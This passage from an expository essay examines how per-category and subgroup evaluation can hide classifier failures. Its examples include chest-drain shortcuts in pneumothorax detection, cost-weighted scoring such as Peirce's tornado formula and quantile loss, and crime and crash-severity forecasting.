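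The radiologist then labelled all the test cases for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and precision fell from 0.90 to 0.60. The model had evidently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. Drains appeared in 80% of the test cases, so those images largely determined the overall score. But patients with drains are already being treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A per-category table would have hidden the difference, because it would have had a single row for pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87.

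A second model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an overall recall of 98.1%, missing about 12 of 643. Recall was 91.1% on cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases and about seven of the misses, and 90.0% on subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the cases. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the confidence interval for their recall is wide, roughly 76% to 96%, but its upper end is still below the overall recall.

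Rarity is only one cause of such failures, and a model can do worse on a common subgroup than on a rare one. On a data set of bone and joint X-rays that doctors had labelled normal or abnormal, a model had an overall AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Implants are easy to see, while the signs of joint disease are subtle and the original labels had missed 40% of cases.

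In *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern elsewhere. In their example, 90% of a category's cases belong to a subgroup with 95% recall and the rest to one with 10% recall. The category's recall is 86.5%, but it would be 52.5% if the subgroups had equal weight. On a collection of standard data sets, balanced accuracy over all cases correlated at 0.946 with balanced accuracy on the largest subgroup, but at only 0.194 with that on the smallest.

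The second correlation is less informative than it looks. Judging from the reported p-values, it is based on only eight data sets, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Scores for the smallest subgroups also vary a lot by chance, which would weaken the correlation even if models treated all subgroups alike. Maxson and colleagues propose a method that predicts each test case's subgroup and gives more weight to cases that probably belong to small ones. It raised the correlation with the smallest subgroup to 0.442. But the training data must already have subgroup labels, so the method can't reveal a subgroup that nobody has thought of.

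Language models are even harder to evaluate, because many of their tasks have no categories. A review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, covers facts that rarely appear in training text, such as local history, little-used languages and rare diseases. According to the review, common benchmarks mostly omit such facts because they draw heavily on exam questions and encyclopaedia trivia, and public rankings seldom break scores down by how rare the facts are. One study it cites found that open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Newer models may well do better, but an average over common diseases wouldn't show whether they do.

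Badhe and colleagues recommend reporting performance by how often a fact occurs or how much it matters, but acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of rare knowledge. Most researchers count occurrences in web text, but a fact that is rare on the web can be basic knowledge in materials science or contract law.

### Searching for unlabelled subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups:

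- Experts list the subgroups they consider important and label the test cases accordingly, as for the hip fractures. This finds only subgroups that the experts think of.
- A reviewer looks through the model's mistakes for patterns, as with the chest drains. This can reveal unexpected failures, but a reviewer will easily overlook a subgroup that appears only a few times.
- An algorithm groups similar cases, and the evaluator checks whether the model does badly on any group. This takes less expert time, but it works only if the subgroup looks distinct to the algorithm.

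They tried the third approach on the X-rays by clustering the model's internal representations. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have noticed the pattern. On the bone and joint images, the clusters did not separate the known subgroups. The method considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so it could not have found a smaller subgroup.

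Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a separate pretrained image model to describe each picture, then sorted the pictures into 15 groups by their descriptions and the classifier's predictions. They first added a fake hospital tag to some X-rays, and the method found the resulting gap in accuracy without any information about the tag. On real chest X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing the images by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, had revealed no group with accuracy that low.

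Their most striking result, on skin lesions, is harder to interpret. One group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had an accuracy of 5%. With so few malignant lesions, at least 684 of the errors must have been false alarms. The method also used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, and gave them five times as much weight as for the chest X-rays, so this group may be mostly lesions that the classifier called malignant. Accuracy in such a group is the same as precision, which is usually low for a rare disease. The search may therefore have found something that an ordinary precision column would show.

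Clustering can also miss a subgroup. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as how a machine produced them. If those differences cause errors, the network's representations may not separate the affected images. The number of groups also matters, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. It instead uses a model that first predicts human-readable concepts, which makes the groups easier to interpret. The method requires such a model, though, and may work less well if the concepts are inaccurate or incomplete.

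Another approach is to predict missing information about each case. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predict attributes such as a patient's age bracket or the image quality from the image itself. They adjust those predictions using a small set of images with known attributes, then look for attributes linked to errors. Doctors can understand the resulting groups more easily than clusters. However, the method excludes groups below a minimum size and examines attributes one at a time, because combinations would leave too few cases in each group. A failure confined to blurred images of elderly patients could therefore go unnoticed.

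Searching through many subgroups also makes the worst-of-many problem more severe, because the search is designed to return the worst ones. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a check in *Measurement Under Selection*. They list yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and compare error rates with and without each property. Then they randomly shuffle the yes and no labels many times to see how large a difference chance can produce. They report a property only if its difference stands out from the shuffled ones and appears again in a held-out half of the data.

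On 160 questions the researchers designed themselves, the check confirmed that a language model failed far more often when a question required three table lookups (65%) than when it required one (7.5%). On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, the check confirmed nothing, although an existing search tool had found groups with high error rates.

Those groups may still be real. In simulations with the same sample sizes, the check confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed a difference 80% of the time only when the difference reached about 36 to 47 points.

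## Choosing how much each category's errors should count

Choosing between two models requires combining each model's category scores, and any way of combining them gives each category a weight. Accuracy weights categories by how common they are, and a macro average weights them equally. People seldom choose these weights deliberately, but they can determine which model looks better.

### Four ways to weight the same results

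The two invented models compared earlier on F1 each classified 900 common, 90 uncommon and 10 rare cases. Model 1 found one of the ten rare cases, while Model 2 found six but also labeled 40 cases from the more common categories as rare. The table scores both models with categories weighted by frequency, with categories weighted equally, with a missed rare case counted 5 or 20 times as much as any other error, and by the worst category alone.

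| Weighting | Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | accuracy | 94.6% | 91.1% | Model 1 |
| Equally by category | mean recall | 59.3% | 74.5% | Model 2 |
| By cost (rare miss = 5) | total cost | 90 | 105 | Model 1 |
| By cost (rare miss = 20) | total cost | 225 | 165 | Model 2 |
| Worst category alone | lowest recall | 10% | 60% | Model 2 |

Weighting by frequency is right when every error does about the same damage. A postal service loses about as much on one misrouted letter as on another, so it should minimise the number of mistakes. This score is also the steadiest of the four because it uses every case. But errors in predicting crimes, diseases or storms rarely do such similar damage.

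Equal weighting suits someone who needs the model to work on every category and has no estimate of how serious each kind of error is. But one rare case here then counts as much as 90 common ones, only because the rare category is smaller. The weights also depend on how people define the categories. Splitting the rare category in two would raise its combined share of the mean from a third to a half.

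Cost weighting is the only one of the four that accounts for how errors affect people. However, someone has to set the costs, and which model is better can depend on them. Model 2 misses five fewer rare cases but makes 40 more errors of other kinds, so it is better only if missing a rare case counts more than eight times as much as another error.

Judging a model by its worst category makes sense when failure in any one category would rule the model out, for example when the categories are groups of patients who are all entitled to a working test. But the score depends only on that category. A model with a recall of 70% in every category would score higher than Model 2, although it would get 300 cases wrong instead of 89. When categories are small, the lowest measured score also tends to be below the true lowest score by chance.

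### Injuries in automated-vehicle crashes

Real models can also rank differently under these weightings. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, tried to predict the worst injury in each of 1,477 automated-vehicle crashes that companies had reported to the US road safety regulator. Nobody was hurt in 90.5% of the crashes, 7.4% caused minor injuries, and 2.2% (32 crashes) caused moderate injuries or worse, including deaths.

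The researchers generated artificial injury crashes for training and screened out implausible ones using other models trained only on real crashes. They compared 16 screening rules on five random splits of the data. The table compares the rule that had the highest mean recall with a forecast of "no injury" for every crash.

| | Accuracy | Mean recall | Recall, minor | Recall, moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
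| Best screening rule | 87.4% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Always "no injury" | 90.5% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

The model is less accurate than the constant forecast and has slightly higher mean recall, and both score zero on the worst category. The screening made little difference. It raised recall on minor injuries from 12.1% to 17.6%, which is about two more crashes out of the 33 or so in each test set. The most accurate of the 16 rules ranked 14th on mean recall, but the rules differed by so little that chance could explain the order.

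A score of zero on the worst category doesn't distinguish a useless model from one that is close to being useful. Li, Ren and colleagues' model gave moderate or worse injuries an average probability of about 1% where the speed limit was 35 mph or lower and 2.7% where it was 50 mph or higher. Both are too low for the model to choose that label. But someone who thinks a missed serious injury is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability above about 2%, so these probabilities could matter when errors are weighted by how bad they are.

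### Peirce's average profit per prediction

Cost weighting is as old as the other scores for Finley's tornado forecasts. In his 1884 reply, Peirce let p be the saving from a correct tornado forecast and l the loss from preparing for a tornado that never comes:

average profit = (p × hits − l × false alarms) / number of forecasts

A missed tornado adds nothing, because people would have been just as unprepared without a forecast. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

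If each hit earns a profit p and each false alarm causes a loss l, Finley's average profit per forecast is (28p − 72l) / 2,803, which is positive if p is more than 2.6 times l. Always forecasting "no tornado" earns zero. Always forecasting a tornado would produce 51 hits and 2,752 false alarms, and would beat Finley only if p were more than 117 times l. His forecasts were therefore better than either constant forecast for anyone whose p was between 2.6 and 117 times l.

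The formula also determines whether Finley's April forecasts were better than his May forecasts, which the other scores ranked in different orders. April had three more hits and twelve more false alarms, so its forecasts were better only if p was more than four times l.

### Quantile loss for counts

For counts, the equivalent of unequal costs is to charge a different price for forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high. Let y be the actual count, f the forecast, u the cost of each crime above the forecast and o the cost of each crime below it:

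loss = u × (y − f) if the forecast is too low

loss = o × (f − y) if the forecast is too high

This is quantile loss. If u and o are equal, it ranks forecasts exactly as mean absolute error does, and the best forecast is the median. Otherwise the best forecast is the lowest count that the actual number has at least a u / (u + o) probability of not exceeding. If a forecast that is too low counts four times as much as one that is too high, that probability is 80%, and the best forecast for a city that averages four homicides a month is six.

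Quantile loss can also avoid mean absolute error's bias toward forecasts of zero. In the district averaging 0.5 homicides a month, the best forecast is one homicide when underprediction counts between about 1.5 and ten times as much as overprediction. A police department can therefore reject the forecast of zero without knowing the exact ratio.

In 2011, the statistician Richard Berk argued for weighting some errors more heavily than others in criminal justice forecasting. Aldor-Noiman and colleagues similarly argue for forecasting the whole distribution of violent crime, because decision makers often want to prepare for the worst case and crime counts occasionally run far above their average. One drawback of quantile loss is that its best forecast is deliberately too high, so adding up such forecasts for 20 districts would greatly overstate the city's total. A budget officer therefore needs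 a different forecast from a patrol commander.

Users differ about which error is worse. *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions* (2017) uses an organisation's past forecasts to estimate how heavily it weighted one error relative to the other. The paper concludes that the US Federal Reserve treated overestimates of economic growth as about 1.5 times as bad as underestimates, while a computer manufacturer put more weight on underestimates.

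Scores with no explicit error weights can still penalize errors of the same size unequally. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) shows this for many proper scoring rules, including the logarithmic score. Suppose homicides follow a Poisson distribution with an average of four. Poisson forecasts with averages of two and six are both off by two homicides, but the low forecast's expected logarithmic score is 0.77 worse than the true distribution's, while the high forecast's is only 0.38 worse.

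### Weighting crimes by sentence length

Quantile loss can penalize overprediction and underprediction differently, but it doesn't determine how much a missed homicide should count relative to a missed theft. One way to set those weights is to use a crime harm index, which multiplies the number of crimes of each type by the length of a typical sentence and adds up the results. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index uses the starting point in English sentencing guidelines for an offender with no previous convictions, which for murder is 15 years, or 5,475 days. Canada's Crime Severity Index uses the sentences courts actually impose.

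Police mostly use these indices to track total harm, but the same weights can score forecasts. The table weights the errors in the invented month from the first section. The homicide weight comes from the Cambridge index, and the other three are round numbers for illustration.

| Crime | Absolute error | Days per crime | Weighted error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 40 | 2 | 80 | 0.3% |
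| Assault | 16 | 20 | 320 | 1% |
| Robbery | 10 | 365 | 3,650 | 14% |
| Homicide | 4 | 5,475 | 21,900 | 84% |

Homicide makes up 84% of the weighted error, up from 6% when every crime counted equally. That may reflect harm fairly, but it makes the score very noisy. The unavoidable error of about 1.6 homicides a month comes to about 8,500 days, compared with about 50 days for theft. Over one month in one city, the weighted score would mostly reflect chance variation in homicides, so it needs years of data or many cities.

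Sentence length is also a debatable measure of harm. Judges punish intent as well as injury, and legislatures change sentences for political reasons. But a public body set the weights for another purpose, so a software vendor can't choose them to favour its own model.

### Forecasting large changes in crime

Cohen and Gorr scored the same crime forecasting methods in two ways. Exponential smoothing had the lowest average error, while the models that use early signs such as minor offences were among the worst. The ranking reversed when they scored the methods on how well they predicted large changes in crime. They argued that police already know roughly how much crime an area has, so the most valuable information is how it will change.

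The forecast change for each area and month was the forecast minus the previous month's count. A change counted as large if it fell in roughly the top or bottom 10% of actual changes, and medium if it fell in the next 15% on either side. A method flagged an area whenever it forecast a large change there. Serious violent crime was so rare in Pittsburgh's 175 census tracts that a rise of two crimes counted as large and a rise of one as medium.

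Cohen and Gorr ran 16 such comparisons, covering rises and falls in violent and property crime in the tracts and car beats of both cities. In each comparison, an early-sign model caught the largest share of large changes. Smoothing probably did worse because it keeps every forecast close to the recent average, which limits average error but makes extreme forecasts rare.

The table gives the results for rises in serious violence in Pittsburgh's tracts. There were 1,603 large rises in 14,525 forecasts.

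| Method | Tracts flagged | Large rises | Share of all large rises | Medium rises | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, city-wide seasonal adjustment | 678 | 337 | 21% | 170 | 171 |
| Smoothing, separate adjustment for each tract | 1,452 | 458 | 29% | 346 | 648 |
| Early-sign regression, 12 months | 1,142 | 419 | 26% | 278 | 445 |
| Early-sign neural network | 1,653 | 596 | 37% | 433 | 624 |

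The neural network caught 37% of the large rises, compared with about 10% for flagging tracts at random. In an average month it flagged 20 tracts, of which 7 had a large rise, 5 a medium rise and 8 neither.

The neural network caught an impressive 37% of large rises, but comparing that with 21% for smoothing is not quite fair, because the network flagged more than twice as many tracts. Half of the tracts that smoothing flagged had a large rise, compared with 36% of those the network flagged. The network caught 259 more large rises and raised 716 more false alarms, counting medium rises as false alarms. By Peirce's formula, the network is the better method if the benefit of catching a large rise is more than 2.8 times the harm of a false alarm. If flagging a medium rise counts as neither a benefit nor a harm, that threshold falls to 1.7.

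The network's advantage comes only partly from flagging more tracts. Smoothing with a separate adjustment for each tract flagged almost as many but caught 138 fewer large rises. However, Cohen and Gorr did not run the most informative test, which would have been to lower the cut-off for the city-wide smoothing method so that it also flagged 20 tracts a month.

The case for early-sign models is weaker elsewhere. For property crime in Pittsburgh's car beats, the neural network caught 33% of large rises and the city-wide smoothing method caught 18.5%. The network needed 406 more flags to catch 50 more rises, so it is the better choice only if catching a rise is worth more than about seven false alarms. For violence in Rochester's tracts, the network caught 22.6% and the best smoothing method 21.1%, a difference of nine rises in six years. The networks might improve, since the researchers chose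 their design by informal trial and error and gave them only four months of early signs.

Falls in crime were easier to forecast than rises. The best method caught an average of 46% of large falls but only 33% of large rises. Cohen and Gorr explain that crime sometimes jumps unpredictably and then returns to normal. A model that keeps forecasting the normal level misses the jump but predicts the fall that follows. A single score for "large changes" would therefore mix an easier task with a harder one, and police have more use for warnings of rises.

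### Who sets the weights

Researchers often set the weights by choosing a score. Cohen and Gorr say that their categories of large and medium change could use other percentages "depending on preferences of police", but they chose the best methods by the number and share of large changes caught. If they had ranked methods by the share of flags that were false alarms, the city-wide smoothing method would have come first for rises in violence in Pittsburgh's tracts. They state this choice and report both figures.

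Police departments know better than researchers what resources it takes to investigate a flagged area. But if a flag leads to more stops and searches, it also burdens residents, and a formula based on officers' time would leave that burden out. So it seems better for an elected body to approve the weights than for a vendor or a crime analyst to set them.

Researchers can reduce the disagreement by reporting how many false alarms a missed case must be worth before one model overtakes another. For Pittsburgh's tracts, the neural network overtakes at 2.8, so people who think a missed rise in violence is worth 5 false alarms and people who think it is worth 20 can agree to use it. For property crime in car beats, the threshold is about seven, so they would disagree about using it, but they would know the disagreement was over whether a missed rise is worth more or less than seven false alarms.

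### Publishing the full table

A weighted score helps in choosing a model, but readers with other priorities need the category results to apply their own weights. Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026) give an example of reporting these results in *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*. They trained a language model to sort crashes by severity from text descriptions and tested it on 3,000 crashes. Its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 78.8% for always answering "no apparent injury".

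| Severity | Test crashes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent injury | 2,363 | 92.4% |
| Possible injury | 290 | 38.7% |
| Minor injury | 271 | 49.2% |
| Serious injury | 66 | 36.4% |
| Fatal | 10 | 17.4% |

The column of test crashes is as important as the scores. An F1 of 17.4% on ten fatal crashes is what a model would get if it labeled 13 crashes fatal and was right about two. One more correct fatal label would have raised the score to 25%. Saroj and colleagues call the figure unstable and recommend reporting the number of test cases and the mix of categories beside any overall score.

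Precision depends on how common each category is in the test data, and researchers often change that mix. *Novel Dynamic Batch-Sensitive Adam Optimiser for Vehicular Accident Injury Severity Prediction* (2026) reports 93% recall and 29% precision for fatal crashes. Fatal crashes made up 0.2% of the original data but about 4.5% of the resampled data, from which the researchers apparently also drew the test set. If recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same on the original mix, precision would be under 2%.

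Even a table of F1 scores is not enough to weight errors by the harm they do, because it doesn't show which mistakes the model made. A fatal crash labeled "serious" may still get an ambulance quickly, while one labeled "no apparent injury" may not. To weight each kind of mistake, a reader needs the number of cases for every combination of true and predicted category, as Clayton recommended, which is 25 counts for five levels of severity.
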